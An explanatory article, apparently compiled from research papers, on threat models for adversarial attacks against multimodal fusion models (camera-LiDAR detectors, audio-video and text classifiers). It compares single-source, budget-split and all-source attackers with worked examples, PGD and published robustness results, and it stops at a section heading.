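# Single-source, budget-split and all-source adversaries in tests of multimodal robustness

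## Multimodal models, adversarial attacks and threat models

A multimodal model is a machine-learning model that computes one output from more than one kind of data, or modality, such as images, point clouds, audio or text. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a model's input, often too small for a person to notice, that makes the output wrong. Researchers attack their own models in this way to measure how robust they are. Before testing a model with a single input, they mainly have to decide how large a change the attacker may make. For a multimodal model, they must also decide which inputs the attacker may change, and a defence can look excellent or useless depending on that choice.

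### How a model combines its inputs

Driverless cars are the usual example. They must locate vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, and they often carry both a camera and a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses and returns a three-dimensional cloud of points. *SARFusion* (2026), a paper on detectors that use both, describes how the two sensors' weaknesses differ. A camera image is dense and shows what things look like, but it leaves depth ambiguous, especially for distant or half-hidden objects. LiDAR gives accurate depth and shape, but its points thin out with distance, carry little information about appearance, and degrade in bad weather. A detector with both can use data from one sensor where the other is weak.

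The other common case is an image with text. Someone uploads a photograph of a shop front and types "Is it open?", and the model needs both to answer. These two inputs overlap much less than those from the car's camera and LiDAR, which both register the same truck, because the question contains almost nothing that is also in the photograph.

Each input channel of a model is a stream, and a model can have more streams than sensors. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, tested a detector on KITTI, a collection of driving recordings, with three streams: the colour image, a depth map made from LiDAR points, and a second depth map computed from the two views of a stereo camera. These streams come from only two kinds of sensor, and anything that alters the scene in front of the cameras can alter both the colour image and the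 stereo depth map.

Fusion is the step at which a model combines its streams. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the common pattern in three lines:

Zᵢ = Eᵢ(Xᵢ)

Z_joint = f_fuse(Z₁, …, Zₙ)

Y = g(Z_joint)

Each input Xᵢ has its own encoder network Eᵢ, which turns it into a list of numbers Zᵢ (its features). The fusion function merges the lists, either by joining them end to end or by a more elaborate method, and a final stage g computes the output Y.

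This is late fusion, which combines the streams after processing each one separately, whereas early fusion combines them at the input. PointPainting, an early-fusion method that *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025) reviews, first labels every pixel of the camera image (road, car, pedestrian) and then attaches those label scores to the LiDAR points before the detector runs. An attacker who shifts the pixel labels therefore changes the point cloud that the detector receives, without tampering with the LiDAR.

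Many engineers distinguish mid-level fusion, in which the model merges features, from late fusion. BEVFusion, for example, merges features on a shared bird's-eye map of the scene (*MLF-4DRCNet*, 2025). In late fusion, camera and LiDAR each have a complete detector, and the system merges only their decisions (*All You Need for Object Detection*, 2025). Mid-level designs dominate recent work on cameras with radar, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026). For models that handle images and text, *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025) found that early and late fusion perform about equally well when developers train the whole model from scratch, so testers can expect to meet both.

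### Adversarial perturbations and their size

An attacker adds a change δ to a clean input x, and δ is an adversarial perturbation if it makes the model's output on x + δ wrong. Testers require the size of δ to be at most ε, the perturbation budget. Without this limit, an attacker could replace a picture of a truck with a picture of a tree, which would make the test pointless.

Image researchers mostly measure the size of a perturbation with one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If an attacker changes the pixels of a four-pixel image by +4, −4, +4 and +4, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, the perturbation has an ℓ∞ norm of 4 and an ℓ2 norm of √(16 + 16 + 16 + 16) = 8. If the attacker instead changes only one pixel, by 8, the ℓ2 norm is still 8 but the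 ℓ∞ norm doubles to 8. An ℓ∞ budget therefore lets an attacker change every pixel faintly, while an ℓ2 budget also lets the attacker change one pixel strongly.

On real images, ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets allow very different perturbations. CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour pictures in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values per picture. The two most common budgets for it are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2, with values scaled from 0 to 1. A perturbation that uses the whole ℓ∞ budget at every value has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. But an ℓ2 attacker may shift a single value by half its range, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids. Since two norms are hard to compare even on one picture, comparing a change in pixels with a change in a point cloud or a sentence will be at least as hard.

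When a model takes several input streams, each stream usually has its own perturbation budget. Jain and colleagues write this constraint as ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ εᵢ for every modality i. A number can't be added to a word, so for text the "+" in x + δ has to mean another operation, such as swapping one word for another.

### Projected gradient descent

Finding the most damaging δ within the budget is an optimisation problem, and the standard tool for it is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued for it as the strongest attack that uses only gradients, and it remains the usual starting point. PGD needs a loss function, which is a number that is low when the model's answer is right and high when it is wrong. The attack then runs a loop:

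1. Start at the clean input, or at a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Its sign at each pixel value gives the direction in which a small change to that value raises the loss.
3. Move every value by a fixed small step α in that direction.
4. Check the total change against the budget. If it is too large, move to the nearest input that the budget permits. This is the projection.
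5. Go back to 2, for a set number of steps.

In symbols, one pass is xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y))), where y is the correct answer and Π the projection. (The attack climbs the loss, so "descent" is a slightly odd name; it descends on the negative of the loss.)

With the budget of 8 and step of 2 that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, a pixel with a clean value of 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 103 and the gradient is positive, the loop moves it to 105, 107 and then 109, and the projection cuts 109 back to 108. If the gradient at this pixel later changes sign because the other pixels have moved, the value comes down again. Under an ℓ2 budget, the projection instead shrinks the whole perturbation, so if its length is 10 and the budget is 5, every change is halved.

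The attack loop needs almost no change for a model with several continuous input streams. It computes the gradient for all of them, then updates only those the attacker can alter. An attacker with access only to the camera changes the pixels and leaves the point cloud untouched. Text needs a different method because words cannot be changed in small steps. In their tests on film reviews, Yang and colleagues replaced one word per sentence.

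### Threat models: goal, knowledge and access

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. A robustness figure without one means very little.

The attacker's goal can be untargeted, where any wrong answer is enough, or targeted, where the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. For example, an untargeted attack might make a car's model miss a truck, while a targeted attack might make it report a truck on an empty road so that the car brakes. With chat models, the attacker often wants text that the developer trained the model to refuse.

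Threat models differ in how much the attacker knows about the system, from white-box to black-box. The attack taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. Plain PGD is a white-box attack because it needs the model's gradients. Few real attackers have full knowledge, but according to the taxonomy, testers assume it because they want to know about the worst case. In an adaptive attack, the attacker also knows the defence and targets it. A black-box attacker cannot see inside the system and can at most send inputs and look at the outputs. Grey-box covers everything in between, such as an attacker who knows which public image encoder a company built its product on.

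A black-box attacker can still use PGD by running it on a substitute model and hoping that the result also fools the real one, which is called a transfer attack. Mądry and colleagues ran seven-step PGD with a budget of 8 against a CIFAR-10 network they had trained to resist attack. The network classified 50.0% of the images correctly when the attack used its own gradients, 64.2% when the attack came from a separately trained copy, and 86.0% when it came from a copy trained only on clean images. With no attack, it scored 87.3%. Reporting only the 86.0% result would make the network look far more robust than it is against an attacker who can use its gradients.

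An attacker's access is harder to define when a model takes several inputs. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks on robots and vehicles into digital attacks, which change pixel values directly, and physical attacks, which change something in the world, such as a road sign. For a multimodal model, access also depends on which input streams the attacker can reach. NIST lists control over the data that a deployed model receives as a single capability, which is specific enough for an image classifier. For a car with a camera and a LiDAR, however, it does not specify whether the attacker controls the camera data, the LiDAR data or both.

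Of the 65 works on multimodal language models that Jain and colleagues tabulate, 58 involve images or video and only 9 involve audio. Much more is therefore known about attacks on visual input than about attacks on audio.

### Scoring an attack, and training against it

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Attack success rate is the share of inputs on which the attack reaches its goal. For an untargeted attack the second looks like 100% minus the first, but authors count differently. Under a stronger, twenty-step version of PGD, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 45.8% robust accuracy. Counted over all images, the attack success rate is 54.2%. Counted only over the 87.3% of images that the network had got right to begin with, it is about 47.5%. Neither is wrong, but anyone comparing two papers has to check. (For object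 detectors, which draw boxes rather than pick a class, researchers report average precision instead, a score that combines how many objects the detector finds with how many of its detections are real.)

Measured robust accuracy also depends on the attack used. The same network scored 56.1% against a crude one-step attack but 45.8% against twenty steps of PGD at the same budget. Any measured robust accuracy is an upper limit, since an untried attack might lower it further, so image researchers now mostly use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected 98 defended CIFAR-10 models from the public leaderboard RobustBench. The best keeps 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255, a big improvement on 45.8%, though the average of the 98 is 53.44%.

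Nearly all of that progress comes from adversarial training, in which the developer runs an attack such as PGD on the model during training and teaches it the correct answers for the altered inputs. Formally, the attacker chooses the perturbation that maximizes the loss, and the developer chooses the model weights that minimize this worst-case loss. Any guarantee covers only the perturbations available to the attacker during training.

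Bunzel found that adversarially trained models on the same CIFAR-10 track score on average 7.59 points lower on clean images than ordinary models of the same or a closely related architecture. Adversarial training also takes more computation as modalities are added, and NIST warns that it may become "prohibitively expensive" as the combinations multiply. With three streams, for example, an attacker might control any of seven different sets of streams.

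### Why several inputs seem safer

A multimodal model might need less of this. If someone tampers with the camera image, the LiDAR still detects the truck, so a model that uses both should still get the answer right. Yang and colleagues start from this intuition and add that in realistic settings several modalities "usually do not fail simultaneously", particularly if the sensors are physically separate.

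A standard three-stream detector on KITTI had an average precision of 93.5 for cars on clean data, but only 14.3 when PGD altered just the colour image. The two clean streams did not outweigh the attacked one. This can happen, for example, if a model averages the scores of its streams. Suppose positive scores mean "truck", two clean streams give +2 each, and an attacker drives the third to −10. The average is −2, so the model misses the truck. A model trained only on clean data has had no reason to learn to discard a stream that contradicts the others.

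A developer can train a multimodal model to give less weight to an altered stream. Yang and colleagues added a small network to a detector to look for the stream that disagrees with the others and reduce its weight, and the detector recovered most of the performance it had lost under attack. But this method relies on agreement among the clean streams, and their tests never altered more than one stream. They left attacks on several modalities at once to future work. An attacker who alters two streams out of three, so that they agree on the wrong answer, might well make the remaining clean stream look like the faulty one.

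It is unclear how much this should worry anyone. Separate sensors rarely fail together by accident, but an attacker chooses what to break. Even for accidental failures, this reasoning fits the KITTI detector imperfectly because two of its three streams come from cameras.

The damage a single-source attacker can do depends on which modality they control. *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* (2025) reports PGD attacks on one modality at a time in a model called HighMMT. The attacks were all the same strength, measured on the model's internal features rather than the raw data, but some modalities were far more fragile than others. NIST concludes that defences which rely only on single-modality perturbations are "not likely to be robust", because attackers can perturb several modalities simultaneously.

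A single-source adversary can perturb one input stream while the others stay clean. A budget-split adversary has one total amount of perturbation to divide among the streams, and an all-source adversary can perturb every stream up to its full budget. The open questions are how far a good result against one adversary carries over to the other two, and which of them resembles the people who might attack a car or a chat assistant.

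## The three adversaries defined and compared

An exact definition of an adversary specifies every perturbation the attacker may use. For a model with M streams, the clean input is x = (x₁, …, x_M) and the perturbation is δ = (δ₁, …, δ_M), where δ_m is the part applied to stream m and ε_m is that stream's budget. The three adversaries can face the same model with the same budgets, and they differ only in which combinations of δ₁ to δ_M they may use.

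### Three sets of allowed perturbations

A single-source adversary with access to stream i may use any δ with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ εᵢ and every other part equal to zero. For example, Yang and colleagues attacked a model that recognises kitchen activities by changing the video frames or the motion frames by up to 8/256, or the sound by up to 0.8.

An all-source adversary may perturb every stream at once, using any δ for which ‖δ_m‖ ≤ ε_m in each stream m. Using one stream's budget does not reduce the others. Tian and Xu (2021) defined their attack this way in *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?*, with one budget for sound and another for video. Setting either budget to zero turns it into a single-source attack.

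For the budget-split adversary, it helps to express each perturbation as a share of its stream's budget, t_m = ‖δ_m‖/ε_m. A share of 0 means that the stream is clean, and a share of 1 means that the attacker has used its full budget. The shares have to obey a joint limit, and there are two common choices:

- Sum-limited: t₁ + t₂ + … + t_M ≤ 1
- Square-limited: t₁² + t₂² + … + t_M² ≤ 1

The square limit is looser than the sum limit. An attacker who treats three streams equally can use a third of each stream's full budget under the sum limit, but 1/√3, or about 58%, under the square limit.

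*Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* uses the sum limit. Each stream m gets a weight w_m, the weights add up to 1, and the stream's perturbation may be at most w_m · ε_m. Joining all the streams into one vector and putting a single ℓ2 budget on it gives the square limit, because the squared length of the vector is the sum of the squared lengths of its parts. *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) does this for pairs of modalities such as vision and audio. With a single budget, every stream has the same ε, so one unit of change in the picture counts the same as one unit in the sound, even if the two units aren't comparable.

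Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, gave a general form that covers the single-source and all-source cases. With I for the set of attacked streams, f for the model, L for its loss and y for the correct answer, the attacker solves:

maximise L(f(…, xᵢ + δᵢ ∗ μᵢ, …), y)

subject to ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ εᵢ for i in I, and δᵢ = 0 for i not in I

Here μᵢ is a mask, equal to 1 where the attacker can change the input and 0 elsewhere. The adversary is single-source if the set I contains only the camera, and all-source if it contains every stream. A budget-split adversary also needs a joint limit on the shares. Wang, Wu and colleagues used the mask to distinguish an attacker who can change the whole image from one who can change only the boxes around cars. The second attack is closer to what someone could do physically.

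They bounded image changes in pixel values and LiDAR changes in metres, and noted that the two are not directly comparable. This is a problem for a budget-split adversary, who has to trade one for the other, but not for an all-source adversary, who never does. Their adversarial training used budgets of 2 pixel levels and 0.3 metres. If a tester added a sum limit to those budgets, an attacker who gave up one pixel level would gain 15 centimetres of LiDAR shift. This conversion rate depends entirely on the two budgets the tester chose.

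### A worked example with three streams

Suppose a late-fusion model adds up one score per stream and answers correctly as long as the total stays above zero. On some clean input the total is 0.8, which is the model's margin. An attacker who spends a full budget lowers the total by 0.7 through stream 1, by 0.5 through stream 2, or by 0.3 through stream 3. Everything is linear, so half the budget does half the damage and damage from different streams adds up:

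fall in the total = 0.7t₁ + 0.5t₂ + 0.3t₃

| Adversary | Limit on the shares | Most damaging shares | Largest fall | Result at margin 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-source | one share up to 1, the others 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.70 | model survives |
| Budget-split, sum-limited | shares add up to at most 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.70 | model survives |
| Budget-split, square-limited | squares add up to at most 1 | 0.77, 0.55, 0.33 | 0.91 | model fails |
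| All-source | every share up to 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1.50 | model fails |

Under the sum limit, the fall is at most a weighted average of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, so it can't exceed 0.7. Under the square limit, the largest fall is √(0.7² + 0.5² + 0.3²) = √0.83, or about 0.91. This model is robust under the sum limit but not under the square limit, so a paper that reports a "shared budget" without giving the limit omits information that can determine whether a model counts as robust.

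Another way to compare them is to ask how far the tester would have to scale all three budgets before the model just fails. The answer is 1.14 times for the single-source and sum-limited adversaries, 0.88 times for the square-limited one and 0.53 times for the all-source one. Yang, Wei and colleagues proved bounds with the same structure for neural networks with two modalities. The smallest harmful perturbation of one stream has a size of at least

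margin / η_m

and the smallest harmful perturbation of both together has a size of at least

margin / √(η₁² + η₂²)

where η_m combines how much weight the final classifier gives to stream m with how fast that stream's evidence can change as its input changes. The values 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 play the part of η in the example.

If one η is much larger than the rest, the two bounds almost coincide. With falls of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1, the square-limited attacker causes a total fall of only 0.71, and the all-source attacker 0.9. With three equal streams, the all-source attacker does three times the damage of the single-source one. The choice of adversary therefore matters more when the model relies evenly on its streams, and a model that relies almost entirely on its camera will perform similarly under all three.

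Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, found the same pattern in a linear classifier with two streams. The damage from a single-source attack is the larger of two terms, one per stream, and the damage from an all-source attack is their sum.

The sum-limited attacker gains nothing from being able to split its budget. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved a closely related result for single images in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*. Their attacker mixes two types of perturbation, using a fraction β of one and 1 − β of the other. Against a linear classifier, mixing two types of ℓp noise is no better than picking the more damaging type for each image. Mixing ℓ∞ noise with small rotations and shifts can be better even then, because rotating an image is a different kind of operation from adding noise to it.

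Splitting the budget can also help an attacker when the model isn't linear. Suppose the margin in the example is now 0.5, and the model can ignore any stream altered by more than 60% of its budget without losing any margin. A single-source attacker can then lower the margin by at most 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, so the model doesn't fail. A sum-limited attacker can put 60% into stream 1 and 40% into stream 2, which lowers the margin by 0.42 + 0.20 = 0.62 and makes the model fail.

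### Why the sets are nested

Every single-source perturbation is also a sum-limited one, because its only non-zero share is at most 1. If the shares add up to at most 1, none of them exceeds 1, so squaring can't make any of them larger, and the squares also add up to at most 1. And if the squares add up to at most 1, again no share exceeds 1, which is all that the all-source limit requires. Each set therefore contains the one before it:

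single-source ⊂ sum-limited ⊂ square-limited ⊂ all-source

A model is robust on an input if no perturbation in the set makes its answer wrong. Adding perturbations to the set can turn a robust input into a vulnerable one, but never the reverse. Against optimal attacks, this gives:

all-source accuracy ≤ square-limited accuracy ≤ sum-limited accuracy ≤ worst single-source accuracy

A model that is robust to the all-source adversary is also robust to the other two, and a model that fails against the single-source adversary also fails against the other two. Robustness to the single-source adversary does not guarantee robustness to either of the others.

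The ordering holds for a given model with fixed budgets and masks. A single-source attack on the whole image and an all-source attack confined to the boxes around cars have no fixed order, since neither set of allowed perturbations contains the other. The ordering also assumes that the attacker finds the worst perturbation in each set. PGD may not find it, so published results sometimes violate the ordering. Tian and Xu's PGD results follow it. On recordings of musical instruments, their model's accuracy was 88.46% on clean data, 13.46% with the sound attacked, 1.92% with the video attacked and 0% with both attacked. On clips of everyday activities, the corresponding figures were 72.42%, 6.22%, 1.90% and 0.77%.

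In both of these tests, the video attack alone caused nearly all the damage. A model that passes each single-source test, like the one in the worked example, is harder for a tester to judge, because passing the tests separately does not show that the model is robust to both attacks together.

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation in a given set changes the model's decision. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that separate image and text certificates do not guarantee robustness when both inputs change, because each change can stay within its own certified limit while the pair falls outside what the two certificates cover. They obtained their own certificates by running the model on many noisy copies of an input and calculating how far an attacker could shift the average result.

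Their test case was a safety filter that judges an image and a text together, on pairs where neither part is unsafe alone. The image-only certificate covered an average ℓ2 change of 3.99, but only if the text was unchanged. The joint certificate covered a change of 3.76 together with one added token (a word or piece of a word), so protecting against that token reduced the covered image change only slightly. Protection weakened as the text budget grew. With an image change of 0.5 and three added tokens, Delattre and colleagues could certify 38% of the pairs, and from five tokens on they could certify almost none, even when the image was barely changed. Nesting explains the steady decline, since an attacker with five tokens can do everything that an attacker with three can.

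The shape of the all-source set creates a further difficulty. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *MMCert*, worked with attackers who may change a certain number of elements in each modality, for example 100 pixels of a colour image and 100 pixels of a depth image. Someone with a defence built for one modality might treat the two images as one input with 200 changed pixels. But that also allows 200 changes in the colour image and none in the depth image, which the real attacker can't make. The guarantee then has to cover attacks that nobody in the threat model can carry out, and it comes out weaker than it needs to be. In their tests on road scenes and on emotion recognition, a defence that kept the two counts separate certified more than a single-modality defence stretched over both. (For ℓ∞ budgets this problem disappears, because after rescaling each stream by its budget, the all-source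 set is an ordinary ℓ∞ ball.)

### A fixed equal split breaks the ordering

The ordering depends on the attacker being free to choose how to split its budget. Many testers instead fix the split in advance, giving each of M streams 1/M of the budget. *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, for example, divides the attack strength by the number of modalities in its adversarial training procedure.

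In the worked example, a fixed equal split lowers the total by (0.7 + 0.5 + 0.3)/3 = 0.5, which is less than the 0.7 that a single-source attacker achieves by attacking stream 1. If the margin were 0.6, the model would fail the single-source test but pass the equal-split test, even though the equal-split test attacks all three streams.

A fixed equal split limits each of the M sources to 1/M of the total budget. Every perturbation it allows is also within the sum limit, so equal-split accuracy can't be lower than sum-limited accuracy. But it excludes the single-source attack at full budget, so equal-split accuracy can be higher or lower than single-source accuracy. Equal-split results are useful for comparing defences, but they don't show what an attacker with that total budget could do. In the same study, moving budget towards the more vulnerable modalities lowered an undefended model's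 accuracy on a set of opinion videos from 22.87% to 21.69%.

### Near relatives

Some other tests look similar to these three and often go by similar names.

**Random corruption**, such as noise or bad weather, may affect one stream or all of them, but it isn't chosen to cause a wrong answer. Suppose a stream has 3,072 values, as a CIFAR-10 picture does, and a linear model gives each value the same weight w. An attacker who moves every value by ε in the harmful direction lowers the score by 3,072wε. If the directions are random instead, most of the changes cancel. The typical shift is √3,072 · wε, or about 55wε, and it is as likely to raise the score as to lower it.

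When Kim and Ghosh added random noise to a camera-and-LiDAR detector on KITTI, average precision for the easiest cars fell from 76.4 to 47.4 with noise in the more sensitive stream and to 28.1 with noise in both. These results match the ordering above, but nesting doesn't guarantee that order for random noise, which is not the worst perturbation in any set.

If a camera fails and the model receives only zeros from it, the perturbation is δᵢ = −xᵢ. This is usually far larger than εᵢ, but it is a single fixed change that nobody has optimised, and it is easy to notice. When Yang and colleagues trained a version of their KITTI detector without the colour image, it reached an average precision of 90.4 for cars, while the standard detector reached 14.3 with an altered colour image. Here, a stream that the developer knows is missing does much less harm than an altered one, so testing with streams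 switched off can't replace an attack.

"Worst single-source accuracy" normally means that the tester attacks the camera on every input, then the LiDAR on every input, and reports the lower of the two accuracies. An attacker who can choose the stream separately for each input can do more damage. Suppose that out of 100 inputs, the camera attack breaks 30 and the LiDAR attack breaks a different 30. Accuracy is 70% under either attack, but an attacker who picks the better stream for each input breaks 60, which leaves 40%. Tramèr and Boneh draw the same distinction for types of perturbation on an image, and argue that the per-input figure is more natural for security than an average over types. Per-input accuracy falls between sum-limited accuracy and worst single-source accuracy.

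This attacker needs access to every stream but changes only one at a time. Someone with that much access could usually attack all the streams together, so the per-input figure applies to an attacker who does less than their access allows.

An attacker **limited to k of n streams** can have at most k shares above zero. With the usual budgets, k = 1 gives the attacker who chooses the stream anew for each input, and k = n gives the all-source adversary. With k = 2, the attacker in the worked example gets 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2. Neither the k = 2 set nor the square-limited set contains the other, because k = 2 allows two full budgets but not a small change in all three streams.

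Control engineers have studied this attacker for longer, mostly without a budget limiting the size of its changes. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) lets the attacker set up to k sensors to any values. The defender doesn't know which sensors are attacked, but the set stays the same over time. Fawzi et al. justify the fixed set on the grounds that taking over a sensor is slow, and that an attacker who switched sensors at every step would be giving up ones already captured.

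They proved that the defender can recover the true state of the system only if any two possible states would produce different readings in more than 2k sensors. Recovery is therefore impossible once half the sensors are under attack. If two of four thermometers in a room are compromised, the readings might be 20, 20, 30 and 30 degrees, and the defender can't tell which pair is correct. If two of five are compromised, the other three still agree, so the defender can trust the majority reading.

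Liu (2025), in *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks*, argues that the defender can sometimes get past this limit. Liu's method computes a candidate state from each possible set of honest sensors, so the true state must be on the list, and then looks for a value that appears more than once. This works if the false readings disagree with each other. Liu accepts that the method can fail but argues that an attacker would find this very hard to arrange. In the room with four thermometers, however, the attacker only needs two compromised sensors to report the same false temperature, and the list would then contain 20 twice and 30 twice.

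## What tests with one attacked stream show

Researchers began by disturbing one stream at a time, first with random noise and then with attacks.

### From random noise to attacks

In 2019, Kim and Ghosh explained why a model with two good sources can still fail when only one of them is noisy. The trouble comes from information that both sources carry. To take small numbers, suppose a model has to predict a + 2b + 3s, where only source 1 contains a, only source 2 contains b, and both contain s. In a car, a might be colour, b depth, and s whether there is an object at all. The weights on a and b are fixed, but the model can take s from either source, and any two weights that add up to 3 predict clean data perfectly. Under noise, these equally accurate models behave very differently:

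| Weight on s in source 1 and source 2 | Error, noise in source 1 | Error, noise in source 2 | Error, noise in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 3 | 1 | 13 | 14 |
| 1.5 and 1.5 | 3.25 | 6.25 | 9.5 |
| 2 and 1 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Each error is the expected squared error divided by the noise variance, which equals the sum of the squared weights in the noisy source. The clean data don't rule out the model with weights 0 and 3, which is very sensitive to noise in source 2. Training with noise in both sources leads to the equal split because it has the smallest total error. But if only one source will ever be noisy, weights of 2 and 1 are better because their worst-case error is 5 instead of 6.25.

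The damage from an ℓ∞ attack depends on the sum of the weights rather than the sum of their squares, so an attack on both sources does 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 units of damage to all three models. Kim and Ghosh proved that training against attacks on both sources can also produce the best single-source robustness, as long as neither source's private information dominates. But this is not guaranteed in general, and in this example such training does not favor the balanced model, which loses 3 to an attack on either source, over the one that loses 1 to an attack on source 1 and 5 to an attack on source 2.

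Kim and Ghosh treated deliberate attacks only in theory and used random noise in their experiments on KITTI. The noise was heavy, with a standard deviation of about 191 brightness levels out of 255 for the image or 15 centimetres for the laser points. When the more sensitive source was noisy, training on one noisy source at a time, and always correcting the worse of the two results, raised average precision for the easiest cars from 47.4 to 71.7. Training on noise in both sources raised it only to 61.5. With their own fusion layer, the order reversed for these cars, with 68.2 for single-source training and 74.2 for training on both, so neither kind of training is better in general.

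In *Investigating Vulnerability to Adversarial Examples on Multimodal Data Fusion in Deep Learning*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2020) attacked MFNet, which labels every pixel of a street scene from a colour image and a thermal image. They measured how well the labelled regions overlapped the true ones, as a share of the score on clean images. With PGD at a budget of 10 brightness levels, MFNet kept 52.8% of its clean score when they attacked the colour image and 55.2% when they attacked the thermal image. At a budget of 40, it kept 28.6% under the colour attack and 33.2% under the thermal attack, and attacking both images lowered the share only to 27.3%.

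With only the colour image attacked at 40, the model correctly labelled on average 11.7% of each class's pixels, which left little accuracy for a second attacked image to remove. With both images attacked, the figure was 11.1%, the same as the model would get by giving every pixel one label, since there are nine labels.

These results probably understate the damage at small budgets. At 10 levels, a one-step attack on the colour image left 41.9% of the clean score, while PGD left 52.8%, so PGD was not finding the worst perturbation. Yu and colleagues concluded that the fusion model was as vulnerable as a single-modal one, but their tables report results only for the fusion model.

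### Three streams, one of them attacked

If a model has only two streams and they conflict, it has no majority to help identify the attacked one. Yang and colleagues used three streams in each of three tasks, so the clean streams always outnumbered the attacked one. In the kitchen task, the model labels each action with one of 126 verbs and one of 331 nouns. On KITTI, it detects road users. On MOSI, a collection of filmed movie reviews, it classifies the speaker's opinion as positive or negative.

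The attacker knew the whole model, including any defence, and used ten steps of PGD, or word replacement for text. The standard model concatenates the features of its streams. The last column of the table shows results for a separate model that Yang and colleagues trained without the attacked stream.

| Task and score | Attacked stream | Budget | Standard model, clean | Standard model, attacked | Defended model, attacked | Model without that stream |
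|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions, accuracy (%) | Video frames | 8/256 | 30.2 | 0.0 | 16.8 | 21.9 |
| | Motion frames | 8/256 | 30.2 | 0.0 | 22.1 | 23.8 |
| | Sound | 0.8 | 30.2 | 0.0 | 22.1 | 25.6 |
| KITTI cars, average precision | Colour image | 16/256 | 93.5 | 14.3 | 85.1 | 90.4 |
| | LiDAR depth map | 16/256 | 93.5 | 1.6 | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| | Stereo depth map | 16/256 | 93.5 | 3.6 | 89.8 | 92.8 |
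| MOSI, two-class accuracy (%) | Sound | 0.8 | 79.8 | 56.9 | 73.2 | 78.6 |
| | Video | 8/256 | 79.8 | 51.2 | 69.9 | 73.4 |
| | Text | 1 word per sentence | 79.8 | 39.5 | 66.1 | 69.8 |

Each of the three attacks alone reduced accuracy on the kitchen videos to zero. On MOSI, changing one word per sentence reduced accuracy to 39.5%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The table doesn't show which kind of data is most fragile, because a change of 0.8 in a sound spectrogram (a picture of how loud each pitch is over time) and a change of one word can't be measured in the same unit.

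### The odd-one-out defence

In a model with k streams, the small network that Yang and colleagues added to find the altered stream receives the features of all k streams and outputs k + 1 probabilities. The first k are the probabilities that stream 1, stream 2 and so on is the altered one, and the last is the probability that all the streams are clean. They also replace the usual fusion step with k + 1 fusion operations. Each of the first k leaves out one stream, and the last uses all of them. The probabilities serve as weights:

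fused features = o₁e₁ + … + o_k e_k + o_{k+1}e_{k+1}

Here eᵢ is the result of the operation that leaves out stream i, and oᵢ is the probability that stream i is altered. If the four probabilities for a three-stream model are 0.90, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.04, 90% of the weight goes to the operation that leaves out stream 1. The altered stream still has some influence through the other 10%.

During training, the developer attacks each stream in turn, computing the attacks against the current version of the defended model. The small network learns to identify the altered stream, and the fusion step learns to give the right answer despite the attack. The feature extractors keep the weights they learned from clean data. On KITTI, this left only about 3.3% of the model's weights to train.

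The defence worked well on all three tasks without lowering clean performance much. Clean accuracy rose slightly on the kitchen videos and MOSI, to 31.4% and 82.0%, and average precision for KITTI cars fell from 93.5 to 90.6. Under attack, accuracy on the kitchen videos was 17 to 22%, compared with 22 to 26% for a model that lacked the attacked stream. That model is a fair comparison because even perfect detection of the altered stream can't recover the information it carried.

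The small network identifies the altered stream more reliably when the streams carry more of the same information. It was right in 94 to 98% of attacks on KITTI and 86 to 95% on MOSI, but in only 73 to 89% on the kitchen videos, where guessing would give 25%. It also flagged a stream as altered in a third of the untouched kitchen clips. On KITTI, each stream on its own gives an average precision for cars of at least 87.0, so a conflict between streams is easy to detect. On the kitchen videos, the best single stream scores 19.0%, against 30.2% for all three together, so a clean stream often gives little evidence about whether another is wrong.

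Robustness to random noise did not carry over to attacks. Yang and colleagues also tested Kim and Ghosh's fusion layer after retraining it on attacked data. Its average precision for KITTI cars was between 4.0 and 9.4, depending on which stream was attacked. Another older method, which learns a weight for each stream, scored between 41.6 and 57.2.

### An attacker who doesn't know the fusion step

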